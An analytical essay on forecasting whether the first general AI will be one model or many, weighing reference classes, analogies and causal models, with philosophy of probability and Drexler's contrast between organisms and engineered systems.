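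By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky sees self-improving AI as a change in the basic structure of the world's best problem-solver and uses different precedents, mainly the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans. Both mattered enormously, so the same rule would give (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 per cent. Neither man did this calculation, and Yudkowsky would presumably dislike it, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a "basic" change. Hanson himself says this is where they disagree.

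Hanson addresses this problem by relying on categories that a community of researchers has already found useful for related problems, which for growth means the categories of economics. In an earlier post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar subjects before applying them to remote ones. He accepts that a new problem may need some new concepts, but he objects to relying mainly on those and ignoring the old ones.

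For architecture, his advice would favour ideas like make-or-buy decisions and modularity, which economists and engineers have tested on thousands of firms and products. "AI service" and "patchwork AGI" have been tested much less. The advice is sensible as long as the tested ideas don't depend on conditions that AI removes. For example, the category "firm" would still be useful for a company run by copies of an AI, but the usual limits on a firm's size might not apply.

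### When a class is only an analogy

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, noticed people using it for trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by intuition, and even the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he saw involved a reference class. The good results psychologists had reported came from reference classes, so they didn't justify the other methods' reputation. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method.

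Yudkowsky worried that people would then just call everything a reference class. He calls a comparison an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. This year's Christmas shopping passes his test for a reference class because it is about as similar to last year's as last year's was to the year before's. Most software projects also pass, and Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for both.

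*The Outside View's Domain*, a short dialogue, uses an argument borrowed from Plato to illustrate how the outside view can fail. Plato argues that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, life must come from death. The other speaker objects that life and death are different from sleep and waking, and Plato accuses him of looking for excuses to reject the outside view.

General AI fails the test in the class of evolved intelligences. People, octopuses and ants all have bodies, nervous systems and a history of reproduction, and general AI has none of these. It passes too easily in the class of engineered technologies, because watches, jet engines and mainframe computers have so little in common that almost any machine would fit among them. A base rate from such a mixed class is a poor guide to any one member. The record of AI is the best of the three classes. The team of agents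 that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem is probably closer to general AI than it is to Deep Blue, so general AI would not be the odd one out. It would have stood out much more in 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote.

A weakness of this test is that its result depends on which similarities matter. General AI resembles a person more than Deep Blue does if we compare the range of tasks each can do, but if we compare how each is built, general AI resembles recent language models and no animal.

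David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), concludes more broadly that every reference class depends on a model of the world. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) tries to find a class for estimating the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un's chances of survival. Kim was a 37-year-old man in a country where male life expectancy was 68. His brother had died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem more relevant than relatives, and dictators of small nuclear powers more relevant still. Narrowing the class further, to those who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, leaves only Kim. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different ideas about what might kill him.

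Manheim's example from finance suggests that choosing a good model can matter more than choosing a good reference class. To forecast share prices, some superforecasters studied how often prices had moved by a given amount in the past. Manheim instead used the probabilities implied by the prices of options, which are contracts whose value depends on the future share price, and reports much better Brier scores. He expects combining causal understanding with reference classes to work better than searching for better classes, at least on difficult subjects.

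But he also warns that a more detailed model can make a forecast worse. Some forecasters of COVID-19 deaths started with a straight line and left plenty of room for error because they knew it was wrong. Others went on to build a model of the epidemic, varied its inputs, and got a narrow range. Then schools reopened or people changed their behaviour, and the true number fell outside that range. A causal model of AI architecture could easily go wrong in the same way, by giving a precise probability that holds only if developers keep working as they do now.

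If Manheim is right, using a reference class does not avoid causal assumptions. A forecaster who counts people as the relevant case assumes that a shared search process matters, and one who counts speech recognisers assumes that developers will face similar choices again. Forecasters can state these assumptions so that people who disagree can challenge them as well as the choice of class.

### The track record

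Forecasting researchers have tested whether analogies help, though never on a question like this one. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) disguised eight real conflicts and asked experts to predict how each ended, choosing from three to six possible outcomes. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam.

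Some experts simply gave their judgment. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and said which possible outcome it matched. The researchers used the outcome matched by the most similar conflict as the forecast. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time and forecasts from structured analogies 46 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for random guessing. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that undergraduates in a companion study scored 29 per cent, so expertise alone improved accuracy very little.

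Green and Armstrong's 2004 working version reports 38 per cent accuracy for experts who thought of one analogy and 56 per cent for those who thought of two or more. Accuracy was 60 per cent when experts had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one, though this figure rests on only 23 forecasts. When experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies, they were right a quarter of the time, whereas the mechanical rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

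The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can think of two similar conflicts may also understand conflicts better, which could explain their results. But among those who used analogies, experts with five or more years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest, which is some evidence against that explanation. The sample was also small, at eight conflicts. Analogies did better in seven of them, by between 2 and 42 percentage points, and worse in the nurses' dispute.

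This result is awkward for Yudkowsky, because a handful of remembered conflicts is an analogy by his test, and analogies did better than unaided judgment. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to rely on base rates, because accuracy fell to 39 or 40 per cent when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all 210 analogies instead of each expert's closest one.

Two tests in business, however, support using reference classes for numerical forecasts. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them at a profit, did better with a whole reference class of investments than with a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment in which investors planned a current deal step by step and expected a median return of about 50 per cent. They then filled in a table of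 similar deals and found that their forecast was more than twice the return on the closest matches. This is good evidence that the investors were optimistic, but weaker evidence that the similar deals gave a more accurate forecast, because the current deal was still running.

The second test by Lovallo and colleagues concerned film revenues. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain how it worked. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 films and rated how similar it was to earlier ones. The forecast was an average of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by similarity:

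forecast = (*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + …)/(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …),

where *s* is the similarity of an earlier film and *r* its revenue. Suppose three earlier films earned 20, 60 and 100 million dollars and have similarity ratings of 8, 4 and 1. Their plain average is 60 million, but the weighted forecast is about 38 million. On average, such forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard statistical methods, and they were especially good at spotting films that would earn little. The inventors of the method ran the test, and 19 films is not many, but using more cases clearly helped here.

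The two sets of results may differ because people were predicting different kinds of things. Revenues and returns are amounts, so averaging many cases partly cancels errors in different directions. A strike or a takeover has one of a few distinct outcomes, and many loosely similar conflicts can outweigh the one that matches. The question about architecture has a yes-or-no answer, so it is more like predicting the outcome of a conflict.

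### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts on several subjects, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these were about AI benchmarks: scores on three tests for language models, and the year in which AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

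| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages in the last row are correct. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Base rates may be part of the reason, since superforecasters are known for using them and AI progress was slower before 2022. The tournament can't settle this, because participants could use any method they liked and it did not test reference classes against causal models.

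Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, so the four results also don't show that experts forecast better in general. The experts had also expected more than superforecasters from climate technology, where they were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology, which happened to be right in one field and wrong in another.

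Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. They would do much worse on a question about architecture. "No change" has no clear meaning for a system that doesn't exist yet, and a trend from joined parts to single models can reverse, as it partly did in speech recognition.

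The tournament also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their opinions about long-term risks. Adopting the views of those with the best recent scores would therefore not settle much about general AI.

### A question with one answer

All these studies measure how often a method is right over several questions, but the first general AI will arrive only once. Suppose one forecaster uses the record of AI and gives a probability of 0.6 that a single model will produce 90 per cent of the output, while another uses a causal model and gives 0.8. A yes would favour the second method by 0.8/0.6, or 4 to 3, and a no would favour the first by 0.4/0.2, or 2 to 1. The answer to 11 such questions in a row would have to be yes before the evidence favoured the second method by more than 20 to 1.

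The evidence is more useful as a guide to procedure. Green and Armstrong's experts did better when they had to list cases and rate their similarity, and when a rule fixed in advance turned the ratings into a forecast. Someone forecasting AI architecture can do the same. Writing down the cases before working out which answer those cases support would make reference class tennis harder to play.

Courtney and colleagues also suggest relying on a causal model when you can state with confidence what will lead to what, and on similar past cases when you can't. McDonald's can use a causal model to choose a site for a new restaurant, because it knows how traffic and local incomes affect sales. But it has no usable model for how to respond to public anger about obesity, so it should study what happened to tobacco and gambling companies.

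By that standard, forecasters have a partial causal model of how many copies will run at once. If the pieces of a project are easy to check, developers will have good reason to put many agents on it. Forecasters have no equally good account of how many models the first general AI will contain, but that question has the closest precedents, so the history of AI is a sensible place to start. Causal models and precedents both give weak support for forecasts about open-ended goals. The only general intelligences with such goals are people, and researchers can't yet say with confidence which kinds of training would produce such goals in a machine. Forecasters who give a very high or very low probability on that question are relying on an assumption they can't currently check with either method.

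## Rules for choosing between reference classes

A forecaster who starts from precedents still has to choose which ones to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that nobody can avoid this choice by adopting a different theory of probability. He found versions of the reference class problem in frequentism and in its rivals. Frequentists, who are usually thought to be the ones with the problem, define probability as a frequency within some class, so they have to choose the class. Classical theorists define it as a share of the equally possible cases, so their answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Propensity theorists define it as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so they have to decide which details belong to the set-up.

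Some theories of probability do escape the reference class problem, but Hájek thought they do so only by giving no guidance. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, gives the example of a survey which finds that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and a 21-year-old named Cheesewright. Strict subjective Bayesians require only that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and respond to evidence as those laws prescribe. They would accept a forecast of 17 per cent for Cheesewright, but also one of 90 per cent from someone whose prior beliefs supported it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly notes that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

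Hájek separated a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that a single event seems to have no probability of its own, only different probabilities in different classes. He thought conditional probability dissolves this problem. The probability that a system is a unified agent given that evolution produced it and the probability given that engineers built it are two quantities, so they can differ without conflict, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The epistemological problem is which of these quantities should guide someone who has to give one number. Hájek conceded that this problem remains, and philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing.

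### The narrowest class

Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves that narrow classes give the most accurate forecasts when forecasters know the frequencies exactly and give the same probability to cases they can't tell apart. Suppose half of all software projects are small, and 80 per cent of the small ones succeed but 20 per cent of the large ones do. Someone who gives every project a 0.5 probability of success gets an average Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gives the small ones 0.8 and the large ones 0.2 gets 0.16, the best possible score for anyone who knows only the size.

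The word "reliable" matters because forecasters usually have to estimate the narrow frequency from a sample. Using *q* when the true frequency is *p* raises the average Brier score by (*q* − *p*)². For small projects, using the overall rate of 0.5 therefore adds 0.09. Using the success rate in a random sample of *n* small projects adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average, which is 0.16 for one project and 0.08 for two. In this example, the overall rate is a better forecast than the rate from one small project but slightly worse than the rate from two.

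Under Reichenbach's rule, the history of AI takes priority over engineering as a whole if its statistics are good enough, because all AI systems are engineered and the history of AI is therefore the narrower class. But the rule can't be used to choose between evolution and engineering, because neither class contains the other. For overlapping classes, Reichenbach said to use the members they share, so a doctor treating a 21-year-old with tuberculosis should look at other 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. For general AI, the shared class would be general intelligences that engineers have built, which has no members yet.

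Williamson argues that the rule also conflicts with standard Bayesian reasoning. Suppose 17 per cent of all 21-year-olds get a cough, but 97 per cent of those with tuberculosis do. Nobody has a separate figure for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis, so the narrowest class with statistics is still all 21-year-olds, and the rule gives 17 per cent for them too. The rate for the whole group has to be an average of the two parts, so

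0.17 = 0.97*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the probability that a 21-year-old has tuberculosis. This is true only if *s* is zero. Williamson keeps direct inference and gives up part of the standard Bayesian framework. The practical lesson for forecasters is simpler: if a subgroup has an unusual rate, the overall rate no longer describes everyone else. For instance, if AI systems are more unified than other technologies, then those other technologies are less unified than engineering as a whole.

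### Relevant features

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wanted a reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not change the frequency. This gives forecasters a reason to stop narrowing a class. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin (2010) corrects Reichenbach's rule in the same way, since splitting a class by an irrelevant feature only leaves fewer cases. For example, a house's street number presumably doesn't affect its price.

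Evolution and engineering are both poor reference classes by Salmon's standard. The simulations by Clune and colleagues suggest that a cost on connections changes what evolution produces, so a forecaster who uses evolution should at least split its cases according to that cost. Engineering should also be split, because the microchips and jet engines that Whitney compared have very different reasons to be modular.

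Nobody can check that a class is homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, point out that Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and no finite set of data can test them all. Ten yes-or-no features already define 1,024 groups. In the table of AI fields, leaving out recommendation, speech recognition and driving were the only two whose leading design was not a single trained model. Both often have to handle live sensor data, which might be the reason or a coincidence, and two cases are too few to tell.

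Franklin's rule is more practical. He counts a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and other features don't already supply the same information. The ideal reference class is the set of cases that share all the relevant features. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried through New York's JFK airport on seven trips when he wasn't caught. The estimate came from the amounts found on Nigerian smugglers arrested there in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but Franklin's rule excludes that feature because nobody had reason to think it was correlated with the amount of heroin a smuggler carries.

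If the data can't show which features are relevant, Franklin accepts prior knowledge, as long as a committee of experts or a cross-examining lawyer can challenge it. We need this kind of argument for general AI, because which features are relevant depends on a disputed view of how AI is made. If the relevant features include being general, being the result of a search and being built by engineers, the class of things that have them all is empty. Dropping generality leaves systems like those in the table, where six of the eight fields have one trained model. Franklin recommends calculating a confidence interval to see whether a class is big enough. A standard 95 per cent interval for six out of eight runs from about 41 to 93 per cent, and even that wrongly assumes the fields are independent.

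### A score for reference classes

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposes choosing a reference class by the methods statisticians use to choose a model. His example is a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, and the defence will compare her with smokers. Cheng argues that a class that is too narrow, like a curve drawn through every data point, fits the noise and predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad misses real differences between cases, as a straight line misses the bend in curved data.

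Statisticians have scores that balance fit against complexity, such as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*.

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability the fitted model gives the data. A lower score is better. To decide whether evolved and engineered systems belong in one class, a forecaster could compare a model that uses one frequency of unity for all of them (*k* = 1) with one that uses a separate frequency for each group (*k* = 2). The counts in this table are invented, except for the three evolved cases out of four, which come from the earlier count of animals and colonies.

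| Unified among evolved | Unified among engineered | AIC, one frequency | AIC, two frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 107.9 | 104.4 |

The proportions are the same in both rows, but AIC favours a single class in the first and separate classes in the second. Estimating a second frequency always adds 2 to the score, while the improvement in fit grows with the number of cases. With eight cases, a real difference of 25 percentage points is too small to justify splitting the class. The formula is also an approximation that holds for large samples, so forecasters shouldn't put much weight on the first row.

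More cases wouldn't fully solve the problem either. AIC can show that evolved and engineered systems are worth separating, but not which group's frequency applies to general AI, because it scores models on outcomes that have already happened. Cheng claims to solve the problem only for courts, where a jury compares two proposed classes and doesn't need the best one possible. Franklin calls the method respectable but notes that some statisticians prefer to judge models by their smoothness rather than by how many quantities they contain.

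### Austrian smokers

Narrow classes tend to have imprecise statistics because they have fewer members to study. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference* (Wallmann, 2017) gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. In the example, 27.3 per cent of Austrian men smoke. If we also knew that 35.7 per cent of 32-year-old Austrian men smoke, we would use that figure for Roland. The conflict arises if we know only that between 20 and 50 per cent of 32-year-old Austrian men smoke, because the figure for all Austrian men is then more precise but less specific to Roland.

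Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng gave a rule in 2001 that depends on whether the two estimates conflict. If the range for the narrow class includes the whole estimate for the broad class, they use the broad estimate because it is more precise, so Roland's probability is 27.3 per cent. If neither estimate includes the other, they use the narrow class.

Wallmann objects that a tiny change in a rate can greatly change the rule's result. If the rate for all Austrian men were 20 per cent, Roland's probability would be 20 per cent. If it were 19.9 per cent, the estimates would conflict and the answer would become "between 20 and 50 per cent". The rule can also recommend strange bets. In an example from 1987, 51 per cent of the balls a company orders for its urns are red, but in its Taiwan division the share is between 1 and 52 per cent. Kyburg and Teng's rule gives a probability of 51 per cent that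 a ball from a Taiwanese urn is red. Someone who wins a meal for guessing the colour correctly should surely say black, since nearly all of the Taiwan range is below half.

Thorn instead estimates the frequency in the narrow class by treating that class as a random subset of the broad one. Suppose a military company has 100 members, including 25 non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Its command unit has ten members, and either two or three of them are NCOs. Thorn counts how many possible groups of ten contain two NCOs and how many contain three, then weights the two possibilities in proportion to those counts. This gives a probability of 24.85 per cent that a member of the unit is an NCO.

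Wallmann shows that the method goes wrong when the possibilities are further apart. If either two or seven members of the unit are officers, the method gives 20.3 per cent, because random groups of ten with two officers are about 156 times as common as those with seven. With two or four officers, it gives 26.6 per cent. Replacing the four with a six lowers this to 21.6 per cent, even though the unit may now have more officers.

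Wallmann's explanation is that people do not choose classes at random. Statisticians divide smokers by age, sex and education because they expect these to matter, and smoking rates in the United States do vary strongly between such groups. He therefore starts from what he calls the natural distribution, which describes how much frequencies vary between the subclasses people use. He then updates it with any available sample from the narrow class.

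Suppose, for illustration, that the natural distribution makes the broad rate worth as much as ten observations. If 8 out of 16 men in a sample of 32-year-old Austrians smoke, the probability for Roland is

(10 × 0.273 + 8)/(10 + 16) = 41 per cent.

With 80 smokers out of 160, the probability is 49 per cent. If the broad rate counted as much as 1,000 observations, as it might if age hardly mattered, the smaller sample would raise the probability only from 27.3 to 27.7 per cent. Wallmann's approach is the most convincing of the three because it uses all the evidence and has no sudden jumps. Its weakness is that nobody has measured the natural distribution, though he suggests estimating it from a sample of people's past inferences.

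Laplace's rule is a special case of this formula, with a broad rate of 50 per cent weighted as two observations. Applied to the AI record, whose eight fields count as about 1.8 independent cases, it gave a 62 per cent probability that the first general AI will rely on one trained model. But AI systems are a subclass of engineered technologies. If only 30 per cent of those had the equivalent integrated design, and that rate were given the same weight, the probability would fall to 51 per cent. The 30 per cent is made up, since nobody has counted, but the example shows that the broad class still has a lot of influence when the narrow one is this small.

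### The Texan philosopher

Wallmann's method requires one class to contain the other. In 1957 Stephen Barker described a harder case, in which the classes only overlap. In his example, Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, 99 per cent of Texans are millionaires, 1 per cent of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers.

Reichenbach thought that no formula could help and that forecasters could only collect data on the overlap between the classes. Kyburg and Teng would give the smallest range that covers both rates, here 1 to 99 per cent, which is safe but nearly useless. Franklin considers the problem unsolved. He says that if the two rates are close, the choice between them hardly matters, and if they are far apart, any combination of them is unreliable. Lawyers might then have to argue whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more for wealth.

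Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, claims to do better by considering pairs of people. Take every possible pair of one Texan and one philosopher, and keep only the pairs in which both are millionaires or neither is. Jones paired with himself is one of these, since he can't differ from himself. If the rates in the two classes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of the remaining pairs who are millionaires is

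*r*₁*r*₂/(*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)).

For Jones, the formula gives 0.0099/(0.0099 + 0.0099), or 50 per cent. This is the same as multiplying the odds from the two classes, since 99 to 1 times 1 to 99 is 1 to 1. When both rates are above a half, the result is higher than either. For example, rates of 60 and 70 per cent give 78 per cent.

Thorn's 50 per cent is only a reasonable degree of belief for someone who doesn't know what proportion of Texan philosophers are millionaires. The two rates are compatible with all of them being millionaires, or none. The choice of pairs still needs defending. A referee pointed out that one could instead use groups of one Texan and two philosophers, which amounts to counting philosophers twice. If 75 per cent of Texans and 25 per cent of philosophers are millionaires, pairs give 50 per cent and these groups give 25. Thorn can rule out the larger groups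 only by limiting group size, and admits to having no direct argument for the limit.

The formula also leaves out how common millionaires are in general. The philosopher John Pollock's similar method accounts for this by dividing the combined odds by the odds in the whole population. If half of each class are millionaires but only 1 per cent of the population are, Pollock's method gives 99 per cent and Thorn's gives 50 per cent. Pollock's result makes sense if being a Texan and being a philosopher are independent signs of wealth, since each then multiplies the odds by 99, though Thorn finds it peculiar. The main problem is that Pollock's population is the set of all objects, including inanimate ones. A narrower population would be better, but choosing one is the reference class problem again.

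Overall totals can sometimes reveal what is in the overlap between two reference classes. Roth and Tolbert discuss Alfred, the only Canadian former boy scout among 1,000 people at a rodeo. Only ten people paid to get in, including nine of the ten scouts and two of the three Canadians. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if nobody were counted twice, so Alfred must have paid, although Roth and Tolbert present this as a case where the classes give conflicting answers about whether he did.

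Forecasting general AI poses the same problem as the Jones example, but without known totals like those in the rodeo example. If a training process finds its abilities, general AI belongs to the class of things produced by search, in which the known general intelligences are people, produced by evolution. It also belongs to the class of things that engineers build. Suppose the probability of a unified agent is 2/3 in the first class and 1/3 in the second. Thorn's formula then gives 1/2, and Kyburg and Teng's rule gives a range from 1/3 to 2/3. If the probability in the second class were 3/5 instead, Thorn's formula would give 3/4, which is higher than the probability in either class.

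The referee's objection matters more here than it does for Jones. Laplace's rule gave 2/3 both for people alone and for the wider count of animals and colonies. A forecaster who treated these as two separate classes would count much of the same evidence twice and get 80 per cent from Thorn's formula. Such double counting is also a problem for formulas that pool probabilities.

Unlike in Jones's case, part of the overlap already exists for general AI. Engineers built AlphaFold and today's language models, and a search through possible settings found the ones that give these systems their abilities. They are less general than the AI being forecast, but they make it at least partly practical to follow Reichenbach's advice to collect data on the overlap.

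### One forecast or many

Roth and Tolbert distinguish between predicting one case and predicting thousands. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within 12 weeks. In every group the hospital has checked, such as older patients or diabetics, both models' average estimates match the actual readmission rate, but they often give different estimates for the same patient. The hospital's choice between them seems arbitrary.

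When two models give a hospital different estimates of patients' risk of readmission, the patients on whom they disagree form a new reference class, which the hospital can use to correct the models. It first finds everyone for whom the two estimates are far apart, splits them by which model gives the higher estimate, and takes the larger group. Suppose the first model's average estimate for this group is 30 per cent, the second's is 50 per cent, and 45 per cent of the patients were in fact readmitted. The first model is 15 points too low, so the hospital raises that model's estimates for the group by 15 points, which lowers the model's Brier score there by 0.15², or 0.0225. The hospital repeats the procedure until the models rarely disagree by much. The procedure has to end because each correction lowers a Brier score, and Brier scores can't go below zero.

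Roth and Tolbert work out what this might take for two fairly good models. For them to agree within 5 percentage points on 95 per cent of patients, with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital would need on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records. The procedure only corrects averages over groups, so any individual estimate could still be wrong. But it does rule out two models that fit the data equally well and still disagree substantially about many patients.

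With a single forecast about general AI, nobody can tell which forecaster is too high, because there is no group of general AIs whose average would show it. Pollock replied to people who care only about one case that "all cases are single cases." If a method of reasoning works well over many cases, he thought, that is reason enough to use it on the next. Wallmann contrasts this with Williamson's earlier proposal to limit the worst possible loss by choosing the value closest to 50 per cent within the range that the evidence supports. For six AI fields out of eight, the range is 41 to 93 per cent, so a forecaster following Williamson's proposal would say 50.

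Pollock's reply suggests that forecasters could make progress by splitting the question about architecture into many smaller forecasts that someone can score. They could predict whether, a year from now, the top system on each of several named leaderboards will contain more than one separately trained model. They could also predict whether the winning system in a coding contest will have run several agents at once, or whether one company could have switched off every part of that system. Those who rely on evolution and those who rely on engineering would write down their probabilities in advance, and the questions on which they disagreed would then work like the hospital's disputed patients.

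This takes many questions, but not thousands. If one side always gives a probability of 0.8, the other always gives 0.6 and one of them is right, it takes about 30 independent answers on average to favour the right side by 20 to 1. Independent answers are hard to get, however. By the correction used earlier for the AI fields, 100 questions with an average correlation of 0.1 provide only as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and adding more questions with the same average correlation could never raise that above ten. Asking about 30 leaderboards that the same three language models dominate would therefore add little evidence. The questions need to cover different fields, developers and kinds of task.

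Roth and Tolbert's guarantee also assumes that the cases used for the corrections come from the same population as those being predicted, but general AI won't be a random draw from the AI systems of 2027. Forecasters can partly deal with this by asking the same question at several levels of ability. For example, they could write versions of the sample forecast for projects that take an hour, a day or a week instead of a month. If single models produced nearly all the output on day-long projects but much less on week-long ones, that would be a reason to lower the probability for month-long projects, whichever reference class the forecaster had started from.

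## Whether AI is made as organisms are or as machines are

Whether people or jet engines are the better guide to general AI depends partly on how it is made. Animals get their abilities from natural selection and from their own experience, while engineers design a machine, test it and manufacture copies. AI development partly resembles both, because engineers write a training program, which then searches for the settings that make the system work.

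Drexler thinks that discussions of AI have relied too much on biology. Even the abstract "rational agent" of AI theory began as an idealised human decision-maker. Theorists removed the human values and limits but kept its role as a mind that decides what one individual will do. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls this deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking.

Drexler's 2019 report lists ten differences between evolved and engineered intelligence. The first three columns of this table paraphrase them. The other two add where the leading AI systems stand on each difference and whether it is a reason to expect AI to take a particular form.

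| Difference | Organisms | Engineered systems | Leading AI systems, 2025–26 | Form it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How units are organised | Separate organisms | Systems of components | A few general models, each running as many copies | None (this is the question itself) |
| Where new abilities come from | Step-by-step evolution | Research and development | Training that developers set up | Depends on what training rewards |
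| Where new individuals come from | Birth and growth | Downloading a file | Copying a file | One model, many running copies |
| What learning draws on | Each animal's own experience | Pooled data | Pooled text, plus practice by many copies | One model |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying models and their parameters | Both | One model, weakly |
| Necessary abilities | General life skills | Skill at a particular task | General skills that users apply to particular tasks | One model |
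| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for a purpose | Scores on training tasks, then usefulness to customers | Bounded goals, if the purpose is bounded |
| Changing oneself | Necessary | Optional | Rare during use, though models help build their successors | None while it stays optional |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional | Copies start and stop, but their notes can persist | Many short-lived copies |
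| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional | Common when users ask for it | Depends on demand |

Most of the ten rows follow from two facts: developers can copy software, and an AI system doesn't have to keep itself alive to have successors. The rows are therefore not ten separate pieces of evidence. None of them is evidence about who will control general AI, since a system can suit the purposes of one owner or of a hundred.

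The word "optional" is also of limited use in forecasting, because it describes what is possible rather than what is common. Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software can run as a tool has the same limitation. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler says that the aim is to analyse options and that "predictions and odds are for spectators". A forecaster who wants odds from the ten differences has to add an estimate of what developers will choose.

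Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as an independent agent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*). This fairly describes how people use AI, but many of those services run on the same few models, and the differences in the table help to explain why.

### Copying and pooled experience

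Robots can pool what they learn, which Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, calls fleet learning. If a skill takes 10,000 attempts to learn, a thousand robots that send their attempts to one network need about ten each, and every robot then has the skill. A thousand animals that can't share what they learn would need 10,000 attempts each, or 10 million in total.

The saving depends on all the robots running the same network, so it is a causal reason to expect one trained model with many running copies. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a similar point about computing power in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He says that the best known way to turn a fixed computing budget into ability is to train one big model, and that splitting the budget among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs, which is closer to what evolution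 does, wastes most of it. Drexler's differences therefore support distributed running units but count against a large collection of separately trained services.

The row on necessary abilities has held up worst, because developers now start from broadly trained foundation models. In the 2019 report, Drexler called it plausible that a general ability to learn requires human-like, open-ended experience, because the only known example arose that way. He answered that a system can acquire skills through open-ended learning and then apply them to bounded tasks. If so, broad training is a reason to expect one model, but not to expect that model to have broad goals.

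Engineers can copy a whole network in minutes, but they can't easily move one skill into a different network. Agents therefore also pass on knowledge by leaving notes, and developers train new models on the output of older ones. Both methods resemble teaching and imitation, and both work between different models, so a mixture of models is more practical than the table suggests.

Knowledge also spreads between developers. Bats had to evolve wings independently of birds, but an AI laboratory, as Drexler points out, can immediately adopt another team's published design and combine it with others. Leading systems therefore tend to resemble each other at any given time, and the first general AI will probably have much the same architecture as its closest competitors. This is a reason to give recent AI systems more weight than old ones.

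### Survival and persistence

Every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Drexler argues that self-preservation was therefore a precondition for every other ability animals have. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and its score does not depend on whether it continues to exist afterwards. Drexler concludes that AI systems will have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role.

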